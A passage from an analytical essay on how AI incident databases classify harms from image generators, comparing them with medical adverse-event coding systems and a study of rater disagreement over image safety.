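AIAAIC, a public repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, has a scheme that covers more kinds of personal harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. It divides these into 69 specific harms, and a coder can assign as many as apply.

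The coder also labels each harm as actual if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, or potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. The label therefore depends partly on what journalists chose to report.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks, supplies two more taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy classifies risks by who or what was responsible (a human, an AI or something else), whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven subject areas, such as misinformation and malicious use, now divided into 24 subdomains.

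In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used a language model to apply both taxonomies to the full AI Incident Database. He points out that the domain taxonomy classifies risks, not harms, so it has no specific category for death, financial loss or property damage. He therefore added ten harm categories based on CSET's. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13. The three added categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can trust), and child sexual exploitation and abuse, all of which are common worries about image generators.

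### When a possible harm counts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The main public databases still differ in how they treat harm that might have happened.

The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as an incident, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a dangerous robot qualifies if a worker unplugs it, but usually not if it detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors keep incidents separate from "issues", which are dangers without an event.

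Under AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, an event can count as an incident even if the harm is only potential. But it must be sudden and publicly known, and it must involve a crisis, an emergency, a loss or some disruption. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a "hazard".

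The table applies these rules to a forged invoice made with an image generator, assuming that each event becomes public.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop owner pays the invoice | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| She tries to pay, but a bank clerk stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Probably an incident | Hazard |
| The generator's own filter blocks the invoice | Usually neither near harm nor an incident | Probably not an incident | Possibly a hazard |
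| Researchers show that the generator can forge invoices | Issue | Unclear, as there is no disruption or loss | Hazard |

The OECD would count one incident here, while the AI Incident Database would count two. The rule about built-in safeguards sensibly avoids recording thousands of incidents against a company whose filter blocks thousands of forgeries, but it also discards evidence of how often people try to make them.

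### One school picture under three schemes

Suppose a 15-year-old boy uploads a classmate's photograph to an image editor and asks for a picture of her slumped drunk at a party. He posts it in a school group chat as a joke. Other pupils pass it on with insults, and she stays at home for a week. A neighbour who sees the picture stops paying her to babysit. Her mother tells the local newspaper, which reports all of this but can't find out which editor he used.

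| Scheme | What a coder can record | What the codes leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, as adapted for the AI Incident Database | Lost babysitting pay, as a tangible harm event; perhaps detrimental content; the involvement of a child | Her distress, reputation and privacy |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Psychological, reputational and financial harm, and perhaps loss of autonomy | Who made the picture, and why |
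| MIT causal and domain taxonomies | A human cause, intentional, after deployment; probably malicious use | What she suffered |

The loss of her babysitting money is probably the least serious harm to her, but it is the clearest entry under CSET's scheme and the only tangible harm a CSET coder could record.

AIAAIC coders could record much more of what she went through. They would classify her psychological harm as actual if the reporter wrote that she was distressed, but a strict coder might have to classify it as potential if the reporter wrote only that she missed a week of school. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately left causes out of their taxonomy so that it would work for any technology.

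It is unclear whether this harm is "intentional" under MIT's causal taxonomy, because the boy meant to make the picture but may not have meant to keep her out of school. The domain is also debatable, because a false picture that people believe could be classified as misinformation.

A database would still record some of what the codes leave out. Editors of the AI Incident Database also fill in fields for the developer, the deployer (here, the boy who used the editing tool), the harmed party, and the system. They would probably tag the girl as a student rather than by name, and would leave the developer blank because the guide forbids guessing. These fields would not show that she had to keep telling people the picture was fake, which Bariach and colleagues would code as illocutionary harm.

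### What coders found in 499 real incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, applied this approach to real cases. They found 499 incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in which generative AI was at fault. For each, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups that suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement.

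Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Autonomy harms were the most common category, and in all but one case they affected someone other than the user. Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents, or about 40%. The output was images in 93 incidents and text in 219. Text systems often failed by making things up, but malicious use was the leading failure for images, as it was for every other type of output.

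This is a good reason to record victims separately from users. It also suggests that company reports miss some incidents. In cases where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. A company that reports only on its own hosted product would not count those cases, even if it reported honestly.

The results are harder to use for counting people whose likenesses were misused. Malicious uses that caused autonomy harms were usually impersonations, such as a fake executive who tricked a company into sending money, while those that caused psychological harms were usually pornography made without the victim's knowledge. Both involve a stolen likeness, so getting a total means adding up cases from different categories without counting any twice.

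Two coding rules also affect the totals. When a report didn't specify whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. When an incident involved more than two types of harm, they kept only the two most severe, judging severity partly by how many people the harm could affect, so a harm to society can take the place of a harm to one person. In the school case, this rule would leave out at least one of the girl's three main harms.

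Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most of the people harmed were direct users and most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. That is plausible, since a similar study of speech generators also found that most victims were not users. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to code the incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

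### Overlaps and missing cases

Critics object that the categories in these taxonomies overlap, and the taxonomies' designers mostly agree. Bird and colleagues say their three main categories are not mutually exclusive, and Abercrombie and colleagues say the same of their 69 specific harms. Bariach and colleagues note that a fake nude can cause both sexual and reputational harm.

Percentages can mislead when incidents involve more than one harm, because each harm's share of the labels depends on how many labels coders may record. Suppose that 100 incidents like the one at the school each cause psychological, reputational and financial harm. Coders who record every harm produce 300 labels, a third of them for psychological harm. Coders limited to two harms per incident produce 200 labels, and if they always include psychological harm, its share rises to half, although the incidents are the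 same. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reporting the share of incidents that involve each harm, along with any limit on the number of labels.

Sidhu and colleagues defend having several taxonomies, though they argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction, because legal duties depend on them and somebody must eventually reconcile them. Each taxonomy can be used to answer a different question about the same event. In the school case, a counsellor would want to know what the girl suffered, the head teacher would also want to know what the boy intended, and the editor's developer would want to know at what stage a safeguard could have stopped him. CSET's framework is also meant to help, because groups that document how they adapted it can work out which of their categories match.

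I think this answers the complaint about overlap, if the original record contains enough facts for a second coder to use. Mylius hopes that language models will make it easy to recode old incidents under new taxonomies, but recoding can't add facts that nobody reported.

The public databases depend heavily on the press. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English in March 2023, and that it probably contained too many newsworthy harms. The OECD's monitor relies on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the relevant events into incidents and hazards. An event's label changes if most articles about it get the other label, so the wording of the coverage can affect whether a harm is classed as actual or potential. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfake impersonations are overrepresented in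 such databases because they are sensational and easy to understand.

Incident-based systems are worst at capturing harms that don't involve a single dramatic event. MIT's tracker rates incidents individually, so it misses harm that builds up over many of them. Atherton and McGregor's guide classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue" rather than an incident. That would apply to the finding by Xu and colleagues that about a third of generated images of blind people and people with dwarfism broke the experts' guidelines. Bird and colleagues put nine of their 22 risk types under discrimination and exclusion, yet a database of events is unlikely to include demeaning stereotypes unless one of them causes a scandal.

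Private abuse is missing from these databases for a different reason. It involves a specific event and victim, but the victim may never learn of the picture or may not want her story in a newspaper. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that companies also have little incentive to publicise such cases. If the girl's mother had gone only to the school, the picture would have done the same damage, but probably none of the databases would contain it.

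## Coding image harms as medicine codes adverse events

Many disputes about what counts as an incident arise because one label covers several questions. When the OECD's monitor classes a forged invoice as an "incident", the label means that somebody forged it, that a victim suffered a loss, and that an AI system played a part. Drug-safety staff record the answer to each such question in a separate field. A company whose pill may have made a woman sick records that she was sick, and can still dispute whether the pill caused it.

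This separation is the best reason to borrow medicine's methods. Two manufacturers may argue for years about whether their drugs damage the liver, but both still file reports of liver damage under the same terms, so a regulator can retrieve them all. Comparisons between drugs are most reliable in clinical trials, where researchers know how many people took each one. Reports from ordinary use lack that number and miss many cases.

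Medicine did not always have a shared system for coding adverse events. According to MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), most European organisations once coded drug reactions with a World Health Organization list, American ones usually used a list from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Japanese developed their own versions. Organisations that could afford it wrote private dictionaries. A drug's data might follow one system during trials and another once the drug was on sale. Converting between systems took time and could lose or distort information. Makers of image generators are in much the same position today.

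### What happened

MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, replaced these lists. It belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules. A separate body, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), updates and publishes the dictionary.

The MedDRA dictionary has five levels, which Oracle's help page *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* illustrates with the word "queasy". When a patient says she feels queasy, the coder finds that word at the lowest level, which holds the many ways people describe the same thing. The preferred term above it is "nausea". Nausea belongs to "nausea and vomiting symptoms", which belongs to "gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", which belongs to "gastrointestinal disorders", one of 27 classes at the top.

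The coder chooses only the most specific term, and the dictionary sets the broader categories it belongs to. Two companies that choose the same term therefore can't classify it differently. A regulator can count cases of nausea, or of all stomach complaints, without anyone recoding the reports.

Some MedDRA terms belong to more than one class. Influenza is both an infection and a respiratory illness, so MedDRA links it to both classes, with infections as the primary one. Analysts who count by primary class count each case once, and researchers studying respiratory illness can still find the influenza cases. A dictionary of image harms could treat fake nudes the same way, since they can cause both sexual and reputational harm. Sidhu and colleagues' worry that exclusive categories may be too coarse to be informative applies less here, because MedDRA's classes aren't exclusive. According to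 MedDRA MSSO, the developers did not set out to build a formal taxonomy.

MedDRA mostly leaves out words for severity, such as "mild", along with numerical test results and the patient's age, sex, race and religion. Those facts go in other fields. Microsoft's image filter combines what a picture shows with how severe it is, for example by making "soft nudity in artwork" part of the definition of medium severity. Someone who sees only the result "sexual, medium" can't tell what the picture showed, so they can't regrade it.

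A dictionary for image harms might group phrases such as "deepfake nude", "he undressed me with an app" and "fake naked photo of me" under one preferred term. MedDRA could supply some of the other terms, since its class for psychiatric disorders would cover a victim's anxiety. But it has no obvious place for a ruined reputation or a forged invoice.

### Severity and seriousness

Cancer researchers grade how intense an event was with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). The current version is the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). Every event in it is also a MedDRA term, so the grades fit straight onto the dictionary. In general, grade 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death. Each event then has its own description of each grade. These are the ones for nausea, slightly simplified:

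| Grade | Nausea |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of appetite, with no change in eating habits |
| 2 | Eating or drinking less, without significant weight loss, dehydration or malnutrition; or a need for intravenous treatment |
| 3 | Unable to take in enough food or fluid; or a need for tube feeding, intravenous feeding or a hospital stay |
| 4 and 5 | Not available |

Researchers call a checkable description of a severity grade an anchor. Two doctors may disagree about what counts as "severe" nausea, but both can find out whether the patient needs a feeding tube. An image harm scale built this way would replace "severe distress" with verifiable facts, such as missed work, a changed phone number or a course of therapy.

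A severity scale for image harms would need new anchors, though, because the medical ones give odd results. Under the general CTCAE grades, an event is moderate (grade 2) if it limits tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money, and severe (grade 3) if it limits washing, dressing or eating. The nurse who stops going to work but can still do all of these might get no more than grade 2. Children's grades depend on how much the event limits normal activity for their age, so the girl who stayed at home for a week after the fake party picture could get grade 3. Her harm would rank above the nurse's largely because the examples for adults don't mention work.

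Drug-safety staff distinguish an event's seriousness from its severity. An event is serious if it meets any criterion on a fixed list in ICH (2003): death, a threat to life, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting or significant disability, a birth defect, or another medically important event. A mild heart attack that puts someone in hospital overnight is therefore serious, while a severe headache that sends someone to bed for an afternoon is not.

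Researchers use severity to describe an event, while companies use seriousness to decide how quickly to tell a regulator. Under the current guideline for drugs already on sale (ICH, 2025), companies should generally send reports that qualify for fast handling within 15 calendar days, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A company that would prefer not to report has less room to argue over a list of outcomes than over a grade.

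The list also has a rule against speculation. A reaction counts as life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if a more severe reaction might have killed her. Li and colleagues, by contrast, assumed the worst when reports of AI incidents were unclear. A "not known" code would have let readers separate confirmed harms from assumed ones.

Somebody would have to draw up a new list of what makes an image harm serious. Nothing that happened to the nurse is on the medical list, unless a doctor judged her condition medically important. A list for images might include the loss of a job, extortion, and any sexual image of a real child. Under that last criterion, a sexual image of a two-year-old would be serious even if the child never knew about it.

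### Whether the product caused it

Recording an adverse event does not establish that the treatment caused it. Naranjo (1981) criticized the usual labels for judging cause (definite, probable, possible and doubtful) because assessors applied them very differently, and proposed a scored questionnaire instead. According to LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, this scale was meant for all kinds of adverse drug reactions.

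The *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* has ten questions. A patient might feel sick after starting a new drug. Earlier studies have conclusively linked the drug to nausea (1 point), her nausea began after she took it (2 points), it improved when she stopped (1 point), and nothing else could explain it (2 points). If the other answers are unknown, they score zero and her total is 6, which makes the drug a "probable" cause (5 to 8 points). If she also had a stomach bug, she would lose a point for the alternative explanation instead of gaining two, and her total of 3 would make the drug a "possible" cause.

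With an image, an assessor has to check whether this particular product made the picture and whether the picture caused the harm. Several of Naranjo's questions work for the second causal link. In the school case, the neighbour stopped paying the girl to babysit after seeing the picture, and an assessor could ask whether the neighbour had any other reason to stop.

Other questions don't apply to images. Doctors learn a lot from stopping a drug and starting it again, but deleting a picture doesn't undo a humiliation, and nobody would repost it to test whether the distress returned. The questions about placebos and drug levels in the blood have no equivalent. An image version would need new questions about the first link, such as whether the file carries a generator's watermark and whether the company's logs contain a matching request.

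CSET's framework requires a direct link between the AI system and the harm before a case qualifies. The drug-safety approach would include doubtful cases and label them as such. That approach seems better suited to images, because the link to a particular product is often the last thing people discover.

### How far an error got

Hospitals also need to record mistakes that hurt nobody. NCC MERP (2022), an American council on medication errors, publishes an index for this purpose with nine categories, from A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error. In B, an error happens but does not reach the patient. In C and D, it reaches the patient without harming them, though in D someone has to monitor the patient or step in to prevent harm. Categories E to H cover increasing degrees of harm, and I covers errors that may have contributed to a death. The definition of harm includes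 damage to emotional or psychological function.

The index would help with near misses, which public AI databases treat very differently. A forged invoice that the generator's filter blocks resembles category B. If the invoice gets through but a bank clerk stops the payment, the case is closer to D. An analyst who wants to count only actual harm, as the OECD's definition of an incident requires, could count from E upwards. An analyst who follows the AI Incident Database could add cases like the bank clerk's. Because both could use the same records, each could reproduce the other's total.

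But "reaching the patient" is ambiguous when the user and the victim are different people. If the man makes a nude image of the nurse and shows nobody, the image has reached him but not her. An annotator who treats the user as the patient would choose C, and one who treats the nurse as the patient would choose B. Someone who thinks making the image already wronged her would reject both categories, because both mean no harm occurred.

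### Separating the product's failure from the person's injury

Medical devices are a closer match for image generators than drugs are, since devices malfunction and many run on software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) publishes the adverse event codes for devices, and its guide to choosing codes (IMDRF, 2026) divides them into seven groups. These cover the problem with the device, the component involved, the person's symptoms and their consequences for that person, and the methods, findings and conclusion of the manufacturer's investigation. Every report should have at least one code from each group.

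One of the guide's worked examples covers an AI failure. A program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays missed a case in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ended up in intensive care. The coder records the device problem as a false negative result and the component as software. The symptom code is pneumonia, and the consequences include delayed diagnosis and delayed treatment. The investigators found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, so the coder records both the finding and the root cause as problems in training or validating AI.

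When the answers are in separate fields, a regulator can count all false negatives regardless of cause, or all AI training problems regardless of outcome. A company can also revise its findings without changing the record of what went wrong.

Two of IMDRF's rules would be particularly useful for images. Its definition of "patient" includes the user and anyone else the incident affects, so the nurse would qualify even though she never used the editor. IMDRF also provides a code for information the reporter doesn't know. Without one, IMDRF explains, a reader can't tell missing information from a field the reporter overlooked. A code for "consent not known" would keep readers from taking a blank consent field as agreement.

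Under the guide, coders also can't record a health effect unless they can confirm that it is related to the device. Drug-safety staff record adverse events without this confirmation. Applying the device rule to image abuse would leave much of the victims' suffering unrecorded, because they often can't identify the product that made the images.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* looks more broadly at what AI regulators can learn from incident reporting in other safety-critical industries. It mainly covers institutional questions, such as who should report and to whom. Its recommendations and IMDRF's codes would solve different parts of the problem, since a regulator could receive every report on time and still be unable to add them up if they didn't use common codes.

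### Keeping the codes usable

Medicine's codes stay comparable because organisations maintain them. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025), written by three MSSO employees, describes how the MSSO maintains MedDRA under the oversight of an ICH committee. The MSSO releases a new version every 1 March and 1 September, and translations into 23 languages follow two weeks later. Users can request new terms, and medical officers review each request. Regulators, academics and healthcare providers get the dictionary free, while companies pay according to their turnover.

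The MSSO can add terms outside the regular timetable in an emergency. The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for Covid-19, so the MSSO added 68 in a special release on 19 April. A new form of image abuse can spread just as quickly, and if the dictionary were updated only once every few years, coders would have to file the early cases under "other".

IMDRF revises its codes once a year. Requests for changes must arrive by 1 September for a decision the following March (IMDRF, *Adverse Events Terminology*). In the latest round, the working group accepted 128 of 380 requests (IMDRF, *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update*, 2026). It also published a table matching the broader codes for device problems to MedDRA, so that analysts can compare reports coded in the two systems.

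Dated versions let definitions change while keeping older records usable. Version 6 of the CTCAE changed, among other things, how researchers grade patients whose laboratory results were already abnormal before treatment, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*. The institute's *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs* (2025) say that a conversion table matches every combination of term and grade in version 5 to its equivalent in version 6. Institute-supported studies that already report in version 5 will keep using it until they end. Version 6 also needed corrections, and *CTCAE v6.0* (Dennis and Fawcett, 2026) mentions a list of them from January 2026.

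OpenAI made the same kind of revision when it moved away from matching images against a taxonomy. If the company published both sets of rules, with dates, and coded the same sample of images under each, outsiders could estimate how much of any change in its figures came from the new rules.

Organisations that exchange reports also have to switch MedDRA versions at the same time. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, last updated March 2026) asks them to coordinate the date.

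Coders need guidance as well as a dictionary. An ICH working group updates two guides with each release of MedDRA, one on choosing terms and one on retrieving data. IMDRF's guide has 20 worked examples, and it added four online quizzes for coders to test themselves. TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)* explains that Australia's medicines regulator assigns the terms before a report enters its public database.

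A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same illness, so staff at adverse event databases compare details such as dates, ages and drugs to find duplicates before they count cases. Image harms would need similar checks, because a victim, her employer and a newspaper could all report the same picture.

Little of this exists for image generators. INHOPE's labels for child abuse images have numbered versions and trained users, but Bird et al. and Bariach et al. published their taxonomies as papers. A coder won't find guidance in a paper for a case its authors didn't foresee.

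### The nurse's case, field by field

The table applies the medical fields to the case of the man who sends the fake nude to the nurse's colleagues. The answers are illustrative because nobody has agreed on the terms or grades.

| Medical field | Question about an image harm | The nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Event (MedDRA, IMDRF symptoms) | What did the person experience? | Humiliation |
| Consequences (IMDRF) | What followed from it? | Absence from work, lost pay |
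| Severity (CTCAE) | How intense was it, judged by observable facts? | Perhaps moderate under the medical anchors |
| Seriousness (ICH) | Did it meet a listed outcome? | Probably not on the medical list; yes, if the list included lost income |
| Causality (Naranjo) | Did this product make the image, and did the image cause the harm? | First link unknown until someone checks the logs; second link probable |
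| How far it got (NCC MERP) | Did anything stop it, and did it do harm? | E if the harm was temporary and she needed counselling; G if it was permanent |
| Product problem and component (IMDRF) | What did the product do, and which part failed? | Made a nude image of a real person; the filter failed |
| Investigation (IMDRF) | How did the company investigate, and what did it conclude? | Not yet known |

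Both of the earlier approaches fit this scheme. An annotator who classifies images by what they show would fill in the product problem, and one who starts from the victim would fill in the event and its consequences. A reader could then count incidents by either field.

The table has no row for consent or for the man who made the picture. Such rows are seldom needed in medicine, because the patient has usually agreed to the treatment and the doctor who prescribed it was trying to help.

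### Where the analogy strains

The man in the nurse's case hurt her on purpose or didn't care whether he did, and medical codes handle such harm badly. In another of IMDRF's examples, a patient's hip implant broke in a fall during intensive sport. The manufacturer's instructions had warned against sport, so the coder records the cause as a failure to follow instructions. An image company whose rules forbid sexual pictures of real people could use this code for every such picture, and its records would show hardly any faults of its own. The hip patient took the risk with their own body, but the nurse never agreed to any risk.

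The guide also tells coders not to record a device's normal function, such as a monitor's low-battery alarm, as a problem. By the same logic, coders would record no malfunction when an image editor does exactly what an abusive user asks. NCC MERP's index is similarly hard to apply because it grades errors, and an editor that gave the man what he wanted made no error.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum lets coders record several causes for one event, so an image scheme could have one code for what the user intended and another for whether a safeguard should have stopped them. MIT's causal taxonomy of AI risks already has a field for intent. But each company would judge its own safeguards, as device manufacturers do when they investigate their own products.

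Identifying the product is harder. IMDRF says that a manufacturer can submit a fully coded report even if it knows only the device's name. A patient with a rash can usually read the drug's name on the packet, but the girl in the school case has a picture with no label, and the newspaper couldn't find out which editor the boy had used. Regulators could still count cases like hers, but they couldn't use them to compare companies.

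Some victims never learn that the picture exists. The CTCAE offers a partial model for coding these cases because it counts abnormal laboratory results as adverse events, even when the patient feels well. A coder could likewise record a nude image that the victim doesn't know about as a finding without symptoms. The CTCAE's general scale would then rate it grade 1, or mild. That grade will seem absurd to anyone who believes that making the image violated the victim's rights, so it would be better to record the violation in a separate field.

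A laboratory result also exists only if somebody orders the test. With private images, often only the user and the company can see what happened. Drug companies already face rules about evidence they gather themselves. RAPS reports that ICH's revised guideline treats a company's monitoring of social media posts as a form of organised data collection. An image company with access to its users' requests and pictures has much better evidence than social media posts, though Abercrombie and colleagues' point about weak incentives to publicise such cases applies here too.

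Stereotypes fit even less well, because MedDRA covers health effects in individual patients and its developers deliberately left out terms that describe populations. When a generator repeatedly depicts blind people wearing blindfolds, there is a product problem to code but no particular patient with symptoms to enter. A device regulator could at least record the fault, since IMDRF has a separate code for the similar case of a hospital finding a defect during maintenance.

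Finally, medicine relies on clinicians to examine the patient and choose the grade. After image abuse, a teacher, a police officer and a platform's moderator may each see part of what happened, and none of them is trained to grade distress. Clinicians' grades are also imperfect. *Evaluating the use of the EORTC patient-reported outcome measures* (Wintner, Giesinger and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which clinicians often agreed only moderately with each other. Patients reported symptoms such as fatigue and breathlessness more often than their clinicians did, and rated them as more severe.

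Cancer researchers responded by asking patients to report their own symptoms through the National Cancer Institute's *Patient-Reported Outcomes version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (PRO-CTCAE)*, which is available in more than 60 languages. Victims who know about an image and are willing to talk could answer a similar questionnaire. The nurse might well rate her distress as severe, while a moderator who saw only a nude figure in a neutral pose would rate it as mild. A form with a single severity field can record only one of those ratings.

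## Reporting disagreement about harm instead of averaging it away

When a nurse and a moderator disagree about how severe a harm is, averaging their ratings can give "moderate", which neither of them chose. Some researchers would keep both ratings and record who gave each one.

The best argument for reporting disagreement is that people disagree about harm because they have lived different lives. A woman whom a stranger once followed home may see a threat in a picture that her brother takes as a joke, and neither of them is mistaken. A single label records only one of their views and doesn't tell the reader whose. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated image whose prompt contained a racist slur against Black people. Every non-Black rater called the image unsafe, and every Black rater called it safe. A majority vote would label it unsafe and hide the fact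 that all the Black raters disagreed.

### The DIVE study

That image belongs to DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and the images they produced. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) took these pairs from a public challenge in which people searched for innocent-looking prompts that led to harmful images. Of the pairs, 450 concern bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence.

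The results come from 637 raters in the United States and the United Kingdom. They fall into 30 groups, one per combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings instead of the more usual three to five. Raters scored, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, how harmful they found the image themselves and then how harmful other people would find it.

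Overall reliability was only 0.24 (as with kappa, 1 would be perfect agreement).

Women rated harm to themselves higher than men did, with an average of 1.08 against 0.85. A randomly chosen woman's rating is higher than a randomly chosen man's with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Among the ethnic groups, Black and White raters differed most, with averages of 1.20 and 0.77. A Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's with probability 0.57. Age made almost no difference. When the question was about harm to other people, the gaps narrowed, and the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters.

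Gaps of this size can still change the results of a safety test. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary test by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. Of the 450 bias pairs, the Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the other panel passed.

### Why 0.24 is not a general figure

The reliability of 0.24 doesn't describe ordinary images. It was bound to be low because Rastogi and colleagues chose pairs that had already caused disagreement. Each pair came with six earlier opinions, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained in a safety policy. The researchers took the pairs with the most evenly split opinions first. All six opinions agreed on 44% of the pairs in the original collection but on only 5.5% of those in DIVE.

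Asking raters to draw on their own values and personal experiences probably lowered agreement further, though it was sensible in a study of differing views.

The group differences are also small. If one Black rater and one White rater gave different scores, someone who always guessed that the higher score was the Black rater's would be right only a little more than half the time. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed DIVE and found that age, gender and ethnicity together explained about 9% of the variation between raters. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge AI harm, found that most of the variation in ratings came from the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits.

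Members of a group also disagree with each other. In DIVE, reliability was 0.26 among Black raters and 0.23 between Black raters and everyone else. Even in the group that stood out most, Black raters aged 18 to 27, it was only 0.33. The groups are also coarse, and "East Asian", for example, included people whom the recruitment platform listed as Middle Eastern. Publishing a separate average for each group would therefore still hide most of the disagreement.

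Country-level culture is harder to assess from this dataset because all the raters lived in two countries. Saakyan and colleagues used country of birth, where they had it, to sort raters into four broad cultural groups. Cultural group added no information about the DIVE ratings beyond age, gender and ethnicity, though it did add some in six of the eight datasets they examined. Among the 887 DIVE pairs they could test, they also found 123 (13.9%) with images that only one cultural group would call unsafe. They treated any rating above zero as "unsafe" and accepted groups with as few as three raters, so some of the 123 are probably due to chance.

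### Trained raters and model annotators

Companies often rely on raters trained in a written policy. In the original challenge, just over four in five policy raters, on average, gave the same answer about each pair later used in DIVE. Their task was easier than the DIVE raters' because they chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" instead of five grades.

By majority vote, the policy raters called 24% of the DIVE pairs unsafe. Two automatic detectors, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, flagged 34% and 25%. The policy raters and both detectors missed many of the bias pairs that the diverse raters called unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues conclude that current safety evaluations may have a blind spot for bias.

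The evidence against the policy raters is weaker than it looks, because the selection rule favoured pairs that most of them had passed. In the original collection, a majority of policy raters called 53% of the pairs unsafe, so the 24% largely reflects which pairs the researchers kept. The researchers also took the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, which makes those raters look stricter. The detectors played no part in choosing the pairs, so the case against them is somewhat stronger. The study can't separate the effect of the policy raters' training from that of their backgrounds, because nobody recorded their age, gender or ethnicity.

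Rastogi and colleagues also tried a small Gemma model as an annotator. Its scores had almost no relation to the human ratings (a rank correlation of about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers prompted it to take the perspective of a particular group, such as young Black women, the correlation rose to about 0.23. The gain may have come from a clearer explanation of the scale rather than from the perspective, because among the prompts the researchers printed, only the version with a perspective defines 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe.

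Larger models may well do better. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on text, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, and none reliably predicted how different cultural groups would judge it. Models they trained on human ratings were moderately good at identifying items the groups would disagree on. An auditor could use a model this way to decide which images need a large human panel.

### What the raters were reacting to

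The raters also left 5,372 comments, which Wang and colleagues analysed to understand the reasons for the scores. Raters commented on 16.8% of the pairs they saw. A third of the raters wrote no comments, and the 14% who wrote the most supplied at least a third of the total, so the comments overrepresent the views of frequent commenters.

Some of the disagreement was about picture quality. One rater saw a badly drawn face and wrote that the image wasn't harmful, just a bit distorted. Another thought the distorted face in a different image was a sign of pain. The task gave no instructions about quality, so each rater had to decide whether a glitch was a harm. Some of this disagreement should fade as generators improve.

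Raters judged the prompt as well as the image. One called the image harmless but added that "the prompt definitely is" harmful. If that rater gave a low score and another gave a high score because of the prompt, the two could still agree about both the image and the prompt.

Wang and colleagues argue that guidelines influence which images raters flag and how they justify their decisions. This could happen with the study's question about harm, which asked how "harmful or offensive" an image was. A rater who finds a picture tasteless but harmless has no obvious answer. However, all raters received the same instructions, so the study can't show how much different wording would have changed the scores.

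Wang and colleagues found that the gap between each rater's two scores was smaller for women than for men, and that this difference barely changed when they removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs. This complicates the argument from lived experience, because if women rate images as more harmful because of what they have been through as women, the effect should be strongest for those pictures. Removing 200 pairs about race and nationality likewise made little difference to the contrast between White and non-White raters. Wang and colleagues suggest that experience may shape people's sensitivity to harm in general, but the groups could also be using the scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses the same ratings to examine how strongly each group's scores respond to severity, with the policy raters as the reference.

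### Rules written for one community

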